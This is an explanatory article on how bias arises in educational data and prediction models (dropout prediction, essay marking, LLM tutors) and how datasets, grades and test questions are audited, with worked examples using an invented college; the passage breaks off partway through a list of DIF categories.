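# Bias and social prejudice in educational datasets and algorithms: how they are audited and documented

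## What is bias in educational data and algorithms, and where does it come from?

Bias in educational data and algorithms is a difference, with no educational justification, in how student records or the software built from them treat or portray groups such as women, Black students, children from poor families or students with a disability. Researchers have documented the problem in standardised tests since the 1960s. It has spread as schools, universities and examination bodies have adopted software that predicts, marks, teaches and advises. *Inside the Black Box*, a 2023 study of college success prediction, cites a 2018 survey of nearly 1,000 colleges and universities in which 89% of respondents reported some investment in predictive analytics, which is software that uses earlier students' records to forecast what later students will do.

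Five kinds of system matter most here:

- At-risk prediction estimates which students will fail or drop out. El Salvador's education ministry could not afford to support every pupil, so Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, worked on a model that picks the 10,000 pupils at highest risk of not returning from a yearly cohort of about 300,000.
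- Knowledge tracing estimates from past answers whether a student will get the next question right. A maths app might use it to decide that a pupil has done enough fractions.
- Automated marking gives a score to an essay or a spoken answer, sometimes alongside a human marker.
- A tutor built on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that produces text, writes a fresh explanation when a pupil asks why a minus sign became a plus.
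- A recommender suggests what to study next, for instance a list of second-year courses for a student who has just passed introductory statistics.

Harbour College, an invented example, wants to predict which students will drop out. Its dataset is a table with one row for each of 10,000 past first-year students. Most columns hold features, the recorded facts the model uses to make its prediction: age, postcode, school grades, first-term marks and log-ins to the course website. One column holds the label, the recorded outcome to predict, which is whether the student came back the following autumn. Training, or fitting, a model means having a computer search for the formula that best reproduces the labels from the features.

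A demographic group is a set of students who share a characteristic such as sex, race, family income, first language or disability. The base rate is how common an outcome is in a group. At Harbour, 900 of the 3,000 students from low-income families left, a base rate of 30%. Of the other 7,000 students, 1,100 left, a base rate of about 16%. A proxy is a recorded feature that stands in for an unrecorded characteristic. For example, a postcode can be a proxy for family income.

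### Error, prejudice and harm

In everyday speech bias means prejudice, but in statistics it means systematic error, like that of a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy. Baker and Hawn's *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, the standard review of the subject, separates statistical bias, such as skewed samples and faulty measurement, from societal bias, where the data reflect objectionable social arrangements.

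Statistical error and social prejudice can each occur without the other. Suppose Harbour's low-income students leave because their bursaries arrive in November, two months after the rent falls due. A model that gives such students a 30% risk of leaving makes no statistical error, because it describes the past correctly, but it penalises next year's intake for the college's own failing. Suppose instead that the log-in counter misses anyone who uses a phone. This is a measurement error with no prejudice behind it, yet it harms whichever group relies on phones.

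Baker and Hawn use a narrower working definition in their review, under which a model is biased when it performs substantially better or worse for one group than for another. They chose it because published research in education had mostly studied such differences in performance. Under this definition, a model that reproduced an unjust past with equal accuracy for everyone would not count as biased.

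Harm also comes in two kinds. Allocative harm means a group gets less of some resource or opportunity. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used a formula to assign British school-leavers their grades. Baker and Hawn recount that students in state-funded schools got poorer grades, while those in small independent schools got grades even higher than their teachers had predicted. The formula was written by hand, so a system can cause this kind of harm without machine learning. Representational harm means a system stereotypes, demeans or omits a group. Baker and Hawn's examples include image searches for male-dominated professions, which returned a higher share of men than labour statistics would suggest.

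### One dataset, from enrolment to the adviser's desk

Baker and Hawn use a scheme from the computer scientists Harini Suresh and John Guttag to trace bias through the making of a model. Historical bias, such as the late bursaries at Harbour, exists before anyone starts working with the data. The other kinds enter as people build and use the system.

Bias can come from who is in the table. Harbour compiles its records in week six, so students who left in week three, many of them working full time, do not appear. The table also holds only 40 deaf students, eight of whom dropped out. A model that got all eight wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of overall accuracy, so a formula that worked better for deaf students would barely improve the fit. Baker and Hawn give a real example: a graduation model by Anderson and colleagues (2019) drew on more than 14,000 undergraduates,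 of whom 44 were indigenous. Its performance for those 44 was very unstable, even though the sample included every undergraduate at the university. Baker and Hawn suggest pooling records from several universities. They also point out that some urban districts restrict research heavily, remote schools are costly to visit and poor institutions often lack good data systems, so the students missing from the data tend to be those who are already badly served.

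Bias can also come from what the columns in a dataset measure. Log-ins are meant to measure effort, but a student who downloads everything once a week at the library appears to make less effort than one with broadband at home.

Labels can group together students in very different situations. "Did not return" covers a student who failed, one who transferred to a better university and one who took a year out to nurse a parent. Prejudice can also enter labels directly. In Baker and Hawn's example, a school records and punishes violence by students of one race but ignores the same behaviour by others, and a model then learns to predict "violence" from those records. They consider biased labels the most worrying fault of measurement. Models are usually tested by comparing their predictions with these same labels, so a model that copies the prejudice appears accurate.

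Fitting a model can add what Suresh and Guttag call aggregation bias, which arises when one formula is used for populations that differ. At Harbour, a missed Friday may be a sign of trouble for a teenager living on campus but not for a nurse who works shifts. Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2014), whose work Baker and Hawn review, built detectors of student emotions such as boredom and confusion. Detectors trained on urban, suburban and rural students together did worse for all three groups than detectors trained on each group separately. Separate training does not always reduce bias, though. When Loukina and colleagues (2019) trained essay-scoring models separately for six countries, the skew between groups grew.

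A model can also perform well in testing but poorly elsewhere, because the students it was tested on differ from those it is later used for. Li and colleagues (2021) trained a model of exam achievement on American students. It remained highly accurate in other rich countries but was less accurate in poorer ones.

The last source of bias is how predictions are used. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report that colleges now typically get at-risk predictions from a vendor, which picks the features, defines the outcome and decides what the model should optimise, while the adviser sees only a list of names. They illustrate this with a composite adviser, based on fieldwork and patterns in 168,550 records at an Ontario college, who has forty flagged students to see in a month. One is a nineteen-year-old, the first in her family to attend college, whom the model flagged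 largely because of her postcode, funding source and parents' education. She is doing fine, but she takes the flag to mean that she does not belong. Another student, who is struggling in his third language, is not on the list because earlier international students completed at high rates, so the model scores him as safe.

Staff can then make matters worse. Perrotta, in *Algorithmic bias and fairness in education*, describes automation bias, in which people trust a system's output over their own judgement and gradually lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) warns that a risk flag can be self-fulfilling, because lecturers who see it may offer the student less support, and the student then drops out as predicted. It presents this as a risk to monitor and does not measure how often it happens. If it does happen at Harbour, next year's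 table will record the dropout as a correct prediction. A college may also use a model in a way its makers never intended, such as grading participation with a tool meant to show teachers which students have lost interest.

Tutors built on LLMs fit this sequence less neatly, because the school did not collect the training text and usually cannot inspect it. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) identifies several points in the model's original development where bias enters, from text collection to the final evaluation. Adapting the model for classrooms leaves some of that bias in place and may add more.

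### Which students researchers have looked at

Baker and Hawn found that most studies compared students by race, gender or the country where they currently lived, and even these comparisons were limited. Only one of the studies they reviewed included indigenous learners as a group, and it had just 44 of them. None looked at non-binary or transgender learners. They found no work on dialect in education, although they think dialect probably explains part of the racial differences in automated essay marking. Nearly all the researchers worked in the United States, and the studies used American census categories such as "Latino" and "Asian", which group together people with little in common.

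They also propose checking for bias across characteristics that neither the student nor the teacher can change, such as race, native language, disability, parents' education and a parent's military service. Lower accuracy for students who cheat the software would not count as bias, because those students chose to cheat. This rule seems sensible, and it extends well beyond the categories that discrimination law protects.

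Part of the neglect is that researchers often don't report demographic information. *Who's Learning?*, a survey of five years of papers in educational data mining, found that between 5% and 59% of papers reported a given demographic category, depending on the category, and only 15% used demographic information in their analyses.

In a later review, published as a 2023 chapter for the OECD, Baker, Hawn and Lee added newer studies and sorted the evidence by region. They included six more American studies of race, many with smaller effects than the earlier ones. They suggest that researchers may previously have left small effects unpublished, or may now be examining a wider range of settings. Some models were worse for women and others for men. Four of five American studies found models less effective for poorer students, and three of four studies on native language found bias against non-native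 speakers. Baker, Hawn and Lee report no evidence yet of major effects by race, nationality or gender in Europe, but there are too few studies for this to be very reassuring. Religion, age, sexual orientation, transgender status and almost every specific disability remained unstudied.

*FairAIED* (Chinta, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the discussion to admissions, course recommendation and curriculum design, and adds a class of bias that arises as people interact with a system. Bias is hard to measure in small groups, whatever the application. In a group of 44 students, one more mistake raises the error rate by over two percentage points. *Toward Reliable Estimation of Algorithmic Bias for Minority Groups* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026) treats accurate estimation of the gap between groups as the first step of any audit, meaning any planned check for such differences.

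### Why deleting the race or sex column does not work

Removing the sensitive column from a dataset, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, fails as a remedy for bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that other features, alone or in combination, encode the same information.

For example, suppose 1,000 of Harbour's students live in two postcodes by the docks, 800 of them from low-income families, and that living there does not itself affect whether students stay. The college deletes family income from the data. A model fitted on postcode alone now estimates the risk of leaving at about 27% for dockside students and 19% for everyone else, only because a larger share of dockside students come from low-income families. The model overestimates the risk for the 200 better-off dockside students, whose real rate is 16%,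 and underestimates it for the 2,200 low-income students who live elsewhere, whose real rate is 30%. Adding more features like postcode brings the model closer to reconstructing the deleted income column.

Student writing can reveal demographic information even when no data field records it. *FairAIED* cites an analysis in which a classifier could identify applicants' gender and household income from their admissions essays alone. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024) cites a similar finding by Kwako and Ormerod that language models infer demographic information from student essays, and that this leads to biased assessments. The same paper cites *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?*, by Jeong, Wu and colleagues, as evidence that score prediction can be racially biased even when race is not an input. In that study, models of school maths performance consistently gave White and Asian students more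 benefit of the doubt.

In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) tested the effect of removing protected attributes from dropout models. Using records of 93,457 residential and 24,198 online students at a large American university, they built each model once with gender, minority status, first-generation status and financial need, and once without them. For residential students, both versions were 83.9% accurate and identified 54.1% of the students who dropped out. For online students, accuracy was 75.8% with the four attributes and 75.6% without them. The gaps between groups also barely changed, and among residential students they appeared for all four attributes in both versions.

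Proxies do not fully explain this result. When Yu and colleagues tried to recover the four deleted attributes from the remaining features, only gender was plausibly recoverable. The attributes also predicted dropout very poorly by themselves. One likely reason the gaps persisted is that features can differ on average between groups even when they are useless for guessing an individual's background. If first-generation students have slightly lower first-term marks on average, more of them will be flagged, even though their marks don't reveal which students are first-generation.

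Putting the four attributes back into the model helped a little. Among residential students, first-generation students fell an average of 62 places in the risk ranking, while the others rose by 27. Including group membership may allow a model to treat the same grade differently for students from different backgrounds. The shift was too small to change the formal measures of fairness.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Lamba and colleagues tried deleting the sensitive attribute in four public-policy problems. In El Salvador, where the attribute was a pupil's age relative to their grade, deletion narrowed but did not close the gap in how many future dropouts the model identified, and it made the list of 10,000 somewhat less precise. Removing race from a model predicting who would return to jail made the results slightly less fair on average. Removing neighbourhood income from a model for housing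 inspections changed nothing.

Removing some kinds of data can reduce bias more than removing others. Baker and Hawn describe a 2020 study by Yu and colleagues in which models that included personal background wrongly predicted lower grades for several groups. The problem shrank when the models used only survey answers and records of online activity, but that meant replacing the whole source of data, a much bigger step than deleting a column. Removing every proxy is harder to recommend, because first-term marks may correlate with family income but are also among the best predictors of who will leave.

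*Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions* tested several public datasets from different countries and found that demographic features did not improve predictions of which students were at risk once marks or activity data were available. This does not make a strong case for using race or sex as a predictor. A college can leave them out of the model, but it will still need them on file to check for bias. Baker, Hawn and Lee explain that finding this kind of bias takes two steps: obtaining data on who the students are, then checking how well the model performs for each group.

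## How is an educational dataset checked before a model is trained on it?

The main checks before training are whether the students in the data resemble those the model will serve, which values are missing and for which students, how well the features predict students' group membership, and whether a pattern found in some schools or courses holds in others.

### Who is in the data

The Open University Learning Analytics Dataset (OULAD) is one of the best-known public datasets in the field. In *Open University Learning Analytics dataset*, Kuzilek, Hlosta and Zdrahal (2017) describe how they built it from the records of a British distance-learning university that has around 170,000 students and requires no previous qualifications. The dataset contains 32,593 student records from 22 runs of seven courses in 2013 and 2014, along with assessment results and about 10.7 million daily counts of clicks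 on course websites.

Six columns in OULAD describe the student's background: gender, age band, region, highest previous qualification, whether the student declared a disability, and how deprived their home area was. There is no column for ethnicity, first language or household income, so nobody can use the dataset to find out whether a model works worse for Black students or for people studying in a second language.

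The seven courses are not a random sample either. The university offers several hundred, and Kuzilek and colleagues kept only those with more than 500 students per run, at least two runs, website data and a significant number of failing students. Four of the seven are in science and technology and three in social science. If a college of art trained a model on OULAD, the model would learn patterns from students very different from the college's own.

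Anonymisation also cut the number of students from 38,239 to 32,593, a loss of 15%. Kuzilek and colleagues required every combination of the six background characteristics to occur at least five times, so that nobody could pick out an individual, and their software did this mainly by deleting unusual records. The paper does not break down who was removed, but the method targets students with rare combinations of characteristics, who are often the ones a bias check most needs. An example would be an older disabled student with no qualifications in a thinly populated region.

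The basic test of representativeness is to compare the dataset's percentages with those of the population the model will serve. Kuzilek and colleagues compared one course with its 2015 intake on all six characteristics, found no statistically significant difference, and concluded that OULAD still reflected the university's students. The course had 4,434 students, so this is decent evidence about that course one year later. It doesn't show whether the same is true of the other six courses or whether the dataset represents students at Harbour College, which would have to make the comparison with its own intake.

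Some people never enter a dataset because nobody referred them. *Identifying Early Help Referrals For Local Authorities With Machine Learning* (2023) used a British council's records to predict which young people needed extra support. It acknowledges as a limitation that 23,420 young people had never been referred for assessment, though some perhaps should have been. Unbalanced samples are also common in research on school computing. *A Systematic Literature Review of Computer Science MOOCs for K-12 education* (2025) covered 19 papers on online courses for schoolchildren. Fourteen gave the gender ratio, and only four of those had roughly equal numbers of boys and girls.

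It is unclear how much harm a shortage of records from one group does. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* tested this on seven datasets on subjects such as income, credit and medical images. It removed up to 100% of a disadvantaged group from the training data but kept that group in the test data. The removals caused less discrimination than the researchers had expected from their reading of the field, and wrong labels combined with strong proxies did more damage. However, none of the datasets concerned students, and the finding may not carry over where the same behaviour means different things in different groups. For instance, Baker and colleagues review emotion detectors that transferred poorly between urban and rural students.

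### What is missing, and for whom

A dataset can include the right students but lack important facts about them. Anahideh, Nezami and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education*, examined ELS:2002, a nationally representative American study that followed pupils from about age 16. The dataset was missing a third of the values for students' relationships with their teachers and a quarter of those for student loans owed, but only 0.02% of the standardised maths and reading scores.

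The simplest way to handle missing values is to delete incomplete rows, but this can change the makeup of the data. Suppose half of Harbour's 3,000 low-income students leave a question about their parents' education blank, and a tenth of the other 7,000 do. Deleting the incomplete rows would reduce the low-income share of the data from 30% to 19%. An analyst should therefore count missing values separately for each group, since the overall figure of 22% doesn't show the difference.

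The alternative is imputation, which fills each gap with an estimate based on the other records. Anahideh and colleagues audited predictions of degree completion before and after imputation. They concluded that imputation introduces bias when the students being predicted resemble past students, as a college would normally expect them to. Since neither remedy is safe, it makes sense to try both, as *Inside the Black Box* did with a national sample of 15,244 students.

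Missing data can make a bias check impossible. The council study dropped first language because 29% of the values were missing and it found no suitable way to impute them. It also reduced ethnicity to "white" and "non-white" because the other groups were small. A model could then work well for one minority and badly for another, and the check would not show the difference.

### How strongly the features reveal group membership

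To measure proxies, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* trains a second model to predict the protected characteristic from all the other features and reports its AUC. At Harbour, the AUC would be the chance that the model rates a random low-income student as more likely to be low-income than a random better-off student. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The dockside postcodes, for example, are home to 27% of Harbour's low-income students and 3% of the rest. Used alone to predict which students are low-income, they give an AUC of about 0.62. Adding school attended, funding source and hours of paid work might raise the AUC much further, so testing columns one at a time is not enough. In data on crime in American communities, *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) found that the single feature most strongly associated with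 race scored 0.73 on a scale up to 1, while a combination of 58 features scored 0.85.

An auditor who finds a proxy must still decide whether the model may use it. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes a search for stand-ins for alcohol use in a model of secondary-school grades. The search found one, very low study time, which the paper treats as an acceptable predictor because study time is clearly relevant to grades. A low AUC does not guarantee fairness. Yu and colleagues could barely predict most of the deleted attributes from their remaining dropout data, yet the gaps between groups persisted.

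### Whether a pattern holds in other schools and courses

Analysts usually test a model with a random split, training it on four fifths of the students and predicting outcomes for the rest. But the held-out students have classmates in the training data, so the test doesn't show how well the model would do at a new school. Leave-one-group-out testing holds out a whole school or course instead.

The two tests can give very different results, as Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, found when they audited seven public datasets. They scored predictions mainly with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the average for everyone:

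R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Say three pupils score 8, 12 and 16, with an average of 12. Predicting 12 for everyone gives squared errors of 16, 0 and 16, a total of 32. A model that predicts 10, 12 and 14 has a total of 8, so its R² is 1 − 8/32 = 0.75. A model that predicts 14, 12 and 10 has a total of 72 and an R² of −1.25. A negative R² means the model does worse than predicting the average.

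Ma and Zhang ran 100 random splits of each dataset and applied four checks, using a simple linear model as the reference:

- **Baseline gap.** The model's average error must be smaller than the error from predicting the average for everyone, both overall and in at least 90% of the splits.
- **Split instability.** This is the ratio I = SD / |Δ|, where SD is how much the model's error varies from split to split (its standard deviation) and Δ is its average improvement over the baseline. The dataset fails if I is 1 or more, because the luck of the split then matters as much as the model's advantage.
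- **Null separation.** Shuffling the labels destroys any real link between features and outcomes. On 30 of the splits, Ma and Zhang refitted the model to 500 shuffled versions of the labels. The real R² must beat 95% of the shuffled ones in at least 80% of the splits tested.
- **Metadata adequacy.** The dataset must record each student's school, course or similar group, and the model must keep at least half of its random-split R² on groups left out of training.

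Three of the seven datasets passed all four.

| Dataset and outcome | Records | Groups left out in turn | R², random splits | R², left-out groups | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OULAD: pass, or fail/withdraw | 32,593 | 22 course runs | 0.471 | 0.410 | 4 |
| Dropout: graduate or drop out | 3,630 | 16 degree courses | 0.651 | 0.527 | 4 |
| xAPI-Edu: level of engagement | 480 | 12 topics | 0.614 | 0.484 | 4 |
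| Entrance Exam: performance band | 666 | 3 education boards | 0.438 | −0.060 | 3 |
| UCI Student: final grade | 649 | 2 schools | 0.242 | −0.097 | 3 |
| Higher Ed: course grade | 145 | 4 courses | 0.041 | −8.79 | 1 |
| MM-TBA: lecture quality | 186 | none recorded | −0.067 | not testable | 0 |

UCI Student is the clearest example of how a random split can hide a model's poor performance at a new school. The dataset holds background information and final Portuguese grades for pupils at two secondary schools. On random splits, the R² of 0.242 suggests a modest but usable model. When Ma and Zhang trained on one school and tested on the other, the average R² fell to −0.097, so a school that adopted the other's model would have made better predictions by giving every pupil the average grade. Ordinary overfitting to quirks of the training data does not explain the fall, because R² on the training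 data was 0.347, only about 0.1 above the random-split figure. More complex models did not help much, with R² between −0.057 and 0.018 on the left-out schools.

This is a severe test because it uses only two schools. The model may have failed because it learned quirks of one school or because the schools differ, and Ma and Zhang acknowledge that their check can't distinguish between these explanations. Either one should concern a college that is about to buy a model trained elsewhere.

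Entrance Exam's failure is more fixable because it is partly due to the use of linear regression. On education boards left out of training, the linear model's performance collapsed, while models that combine many decision trees reached an R² of 0.32 to 0.35. Ma and Zhang kept the linear model as their reference because they wanted to flag weak datasets, and a sufficiently complex model might hide the weakness.

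Ma and Zhang initially misjudged xAPI-Edu. Each of its 12 topics had its own column, holding 1 for students on that topic and 0 for everyone else. When they held out a topic for testing, its column was 0 for every student in the training data, so the model could not learn a weight for it. The column was then 1 for every student in the test data, and R² was −2.03. Removing the topic columns raised R² to 0.484, and the dataset passed four checks instead of three. Ma and Zhang present this as evidence that their audit can distinguish real fragility from a coding artefact. It also shows how easily auditors can misjudge a sound dataset when they overlook how its columns are encoded.

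OULAD passed, but the result needs some qualification. The features include average assessment scores and the number of assessments submitted, which are so closely related to whether a student passes that good predictions are partly to be expected. R² also varied widely between course runs, averaging 0.410 but ranging from 0.041, where the model was almost useless, to 0.654.

Researchers also prepare OULAD in different ways, so two studies of it may describe quite different students. Ma and Zhang list it as having no missing values, while *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) counts 1,111 missing deprivation bands. The survey drops incomplete records and everyone who withdrew, which leaves 21,562 students and about two passes for every failure. Ma and Zhang count withdrawal as failure, so failures outnumber passes in their version.

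Ma and Zhang call their thresholds starting points, and seven datasets are too few to calibrate them. They also acknowledge that their audit doesn't cover fairness. It groups data by school, course and topic, so a dataset could pass every check even if models trained on it made far more mistakes about disabled students. Only comparing a model's performance across demographic groups would reveal that. An injustice could even help a dataset pass if it was consistent. If Harbour's late bursaries drove out low-income students in every course and every year, the pattern would also hold on left-out courses.

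### When nobody recorded who the students were

Researchers often lack the demographic records that a bias check needs. *Who's Learning?* examined 385 papers from 2015 to 2019 and judged that students' backgrounds could have affected the results in 288. Most of these reported students' level of education, but only 25% reported gender, 9% race and 5% socioeconomic status. So few mentioned first language or disability that the survey left both out of its count.

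Only five of the 288 papers tested a model on separate demographic groups. About four times as many used demographic information as model features. *Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions* cites an earlier review which found that six of the ten features most used to predict student success between 2007 and 2018 were demographic. Researchers who have demographic data seem to use it mostly to improve predictions and rarely to check them for bias.

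Baker and colleagues partly blame privacy rules for missing demographic data. An American researcher may need parental consent to collect such data but no consent if the study omits it, which is a strong reason to leave it out. They warn that proposed privacy laws in many countries could make bias impossible to detect by stopping companies from collecting data on students' identities or from keeping usage records until the outcomes are known. They would prefer governments to require a standard minimum set of demographic fields, with good security, and to give companies that follow the rules some protection from liability.

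The case for privacy is also strong. Kuzilek and colleagues warned that OULAD's six background characteristics could identify a student when combined with other public sources. The university's students had no way to opt out of this kind of research. Dong and Wang (2026) note in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* that American law originally restricted lenders' collection of demographic data to prevent deliberate discrimination. They also think it is reasonable for people to hesitate to disclose their sexual orientation. A school's list of its gay or transgender pupils could do serious harm if it leaked.

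Where the law allows a college to hold demographic data, it can reduce the conflict between protecting privacy and checking for bias by keeping that data in a separate file that only its auditors can open. Small groups remain difficult. If a category has only four students, each is easier to identify than in a larger group, and bias against them is harder to detect.

When records are missing, analysts can use several workarounds, each with its own errors. The most direct is a voluntary survey. *Using Large Language Models for Automated Grading of Student Writing about Science* (2024) used data only from online learners who completed an optional survey and agreed to take part. It describes them as representative of learners on the course platform Coursera, but probably not of the world. The claim about Coursera assumes that learners who answer the survey resemble those who don't.

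At Harbour that assumption could easily fail. Suppose 80% of the students who stay answer a question about family income, but only 40% of those who leave do. If the true dropout rates are 30% for low-income students and 16% for the rest, the rates among students who answered would be 18% and 9%, and the gap would shrink from 14 percentage points to 9.

Data about where students live can be used without asking them about their own circumstances. OULAD's deprivation band describes the area where a student lived, as *ouladFormat R package* (2025) explains. Students who failed or withdrew came disproportionately from more deprived areas, but this is weaker evidence about poor students than it looks, because some people in deprived areas are well off and many poor people live elsewhere. If Harbour used its dockside postcodes to identify low-income students, it would miss 2,200 of the 3,000 and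 measure a dropout gap of 8 points instead of 14. An individual measure is usually better where one exists. Eedi, a dataset of school pupils' answers to maths questions, records whether each pupil qualifies for free school meals or related funding, according to *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026).

Analysts can also infer characteristics from other data. A common American method estimates race from a person's surname and address, and the US consumer finance regulator used it in 2013 to detect racial disparities in car loans. Even if an inference method makes few errors overall, it can bias an audit if those errors are related to the outcome. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021) cites earlier work in which proxies trained to minimise error still produced substantially biased audits.

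Dong and Wang consider whether such inferences are accurate separately from whether it is acceptable to make them. They argue that guessing gender from names is a valid way to measure discrimination against women across a whole dataset, partly because discrimination often depends on the gender that other people perceive. The method can't measure discrimination against transgender and non-binary people, and it misgenders some of them. Dong and Wang would allow it only for anti-discrimination work that cannot reasonably be done another way, with the harm kept as low as possible.

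In *Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How*, Cock, Bilal and colleagues (2022) prepare a dataset without demographic data by rebalancing it according to how students behave. They assume that background is a rough stand-in for behaviour. Checking whether the method had made a model fairer would still require demographic records.

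## Are the grades and test questions in the data themselves biased?

Sometimes they are, and bias in the label is the hardest kind to detect, because analysts check a model's predictions against the label. Suppose Harbour College wants to predict essay marks, and its markers give a first-generation student 57 for an essay that would earn other students 62. A model that reproduces these marks has zero error for both groups, so comparing errors between groups doesn't reveal the bias. A fairer model that predicted 62 for the first-generation student would appear to be five marks out. Essay-scoring software has the same problem, since its developers use human marks as their standard.

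Finding bias in grades or test questions requires evidence from outside the dataset. For grades, researchers either give teachers identical work under different names or compare teachers' grades with those of examiners who don't know whose work they are reading. For test questions, they compare how students of similar ability from different groups answer.

### Identical work under different names

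*How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (Education Next, 2021) describes an experiment by David Quinn, an education researcher at the University of Southern California. Quinn showed 1,549 American teachers a short handwritten story about a weekend, supposedly by a boy in second grade. Each teacher saw one of two versions, chosen at random. The versions were identical except that the boy's brother was named Dashawn in one, to suggest a Black family, and Connor in the other, to suggest a white one.

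The teachers first rated the story on a seven-point scale from "far below" to "far above" grade level, with no criteria. About 35% rated the Connor version at grade level or above, compared with about 30% for the Dashawn version, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. They then used a four-point rubric that asked only how well the writer recounted an event, and about 37% gave each version one of the top two ratings.

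The result is encouraging for rubrics, but the rubric also had fewer points than the first scale, covered a narrower skill and always came second. The teachers were also marking a stranger's work, so Quinn does not claim that rubrics would remove bias in a real classroom. Neither of the study's measures of racial attitudes predicted which teachers would mark the Dashawn version down, so a school could not have used either measure to identify biased markers.

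Experiments in Europe have given mixed results. Sprietsma (2012), in *Discrimination in grading*, found that German primary teachers gave the same essays significantly worse grades when they had Turkish names on them. Van Ewijk (2010), in *Same Work, Lower Grade*, found no such effect in the Netherlands, where 113 teachers marked the same ten essays by eleven-year-olds, some with Turkish or Moroccan names and the rest with Dutch names. The names changed the average grade by little more than 1% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely grades are spread. The effect of the names varied between teachers no more than chance would predict, so the small average was not the result of opposite biases cancelling out.

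Van Ewijk gave the teachers specific marking criteria, which may explain some of the difference from Quinn's first task, but probably not all of it. A French experiment with 631 teachers, *Can Racial Bias in Teachers’ Decisions Be Reduced*, gave a rubric to only some of them, and its preliminary results show no gap in grades between essays with North African names and those with French names.

In Spain, by contrast, trainee teachers gave slightly higher marks to students with Moroccan-origin names. For *Teacher Bias in Assessments by Student Ascribed Status*, Gil-Hernández, Pañeda-Fernández and colleagues (2024) asked 1,717 trainee teachers to mark an essay and read a short file about its author. Essays under Moroccan-origin names received 0.2 points more out of ten than identical essays under Spanish names. Marks were also 0.2 points higher when the file mentioned a visit to an art museum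 rather than a reality television show. Both effects are small compared with the 2.8-point difference between a good essay and a bad one.

Studies find bias more consistently when teachers judge a student's future. The teachers in Van Ewijk's study marked minority students fairly but expected them to enter lower secondary-school tracks. The Spanish trainees marked Moroccan-origin students generously but thought them less likely to reach the academic track. The French teachers and those in Sprietsma's study discriminated in their track recommendations. Gil-Hernández and colleagues suggest that teachers rely on their beliefs about a student's group when they lack information about the student, and they have less information when predicting the distant future than when marking an essay. If so, an analyst should be warier of predicted grades or track recommendations than of marks for a particular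 piece of work.

### Teachers' marks against blind marks

Finland's school-leaving exams allow a similar comparison with real students. The student's teacher marks the answers first, then an external examiner who cannot see the student's name marks them using the same scoring guide. *The extent and consequences of teacher biases against immigrants* (Sahlström and Silliman, 2024) found that, relative to native students, immigrant students scored 0.06 standard deviations lower with their teachers than with the examiners. The gap was close to zero in mathematics and largest in subjects such as literature and foreign languages, where teachers have more discretion. High-achieving immigrants accounted for nearly all of the gap. The true gap could be larger, because the examiners see the teacher's provisional mark and may move their own marks towards it.

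Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme (2026), in *Discrimination in Grading*, found the opposite pattern in Germany. They compared school report grades with anonymously marked national tests for more than 80,000 students in each of two subjects. Ethnic minority students scored lower on both, but the gap was smaller in teachers' grades, by 0.26 standard deviations in German and 0.20 in maths. About half of this difference arose because minority students were more often in classes or schools that graded leniently. The evidence is less direct than Finland's because report grades also reward speaking in class, so teachers may be giving credit for something the test did not measure.

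Many earlier studies compared the grades of students with equal test scores and concluded that teachers marked minority students down. This method can show bias where there is none, because a test score depends partly on luck. Suppose two students both score 60, one from a group that averages 50 and one from a group that averages 70. The first is more likely to have scored above their usual level, and the second below it. A teacher who has seen a year of their work might then fairly give the first a lower grade. Bredtmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhu that corrected for this in American data and found that teachers rated Black students above White students with the same test performance.

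An analyst therefore can't assume that marks are biased against a minority, or correct them by adding a fixed number of points. Harbour would learn more by asking a second marker to re-mark a sample of its own scripts with the names removed, although this wouldn't show whether the exam questions were fair.

### How test makers check their questions

The testing industry has long checked for differential item functioning (DIF), where a question is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. Zieky (2003) explains in *A DIF Primer* how the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test maker, runs this check. Analysts compare a focal group, such as Black or female students, with a reference group, usually White or male students. They match students on total test score, assuming that people with similar totals have similar ability.

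A gap in correct answers is weak evidence that a question is biased unless the groups are matched by overall score. Suppose low-scoring students have a 40% chance of answering a question correctly and high-scoring students have an 80% chance, whichever group they belong to. If half the reference group and three quarters of the focal group are low-scoring, 60% of the reference group and 50% of the focal group would answer correctly, even though students with similar scores have the same chance in both groups.

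Here is a question with the same overall gap, but with both groups split evenly between the bands:

| Score band | Reference, right (A) | Reference, wrong (B) | Focal, right (C) | Focal, wrong (D) | Total (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 60 | 30 | 70 | 200 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 70 | 30 | 200 |

The focal group now does worse within each band. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio combines the bands into one figure:

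α = (sum of A·D/N) / (sum of B·C/N)

For the low band, A·D/N is 40 × 70 / 200 = 14 and B·C/N is 60 × 30 / 200 = 9. For the high band, they are 12 and 7. The ratio is therefore (14 + 12) / (9 + 7) = 1.625, so the odds of a right answer are about 1.6 times as high for the reference group as for focal-group students with similar total scores. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

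ETS converts the ratio to a scale centred on zero:

ETS value = −2.35 × ln(α) = −2.35 × ln(1.625) ≈ −1.14

Negative values mean the question favours the reference group, and positive values mean it favours the focal group. ETS then sorts questions into three categories:

- **A, negligible:** the value is smaller than 1 in either direction, or is not significantly different from zero.
- **B, moderate:** everything between A and C.
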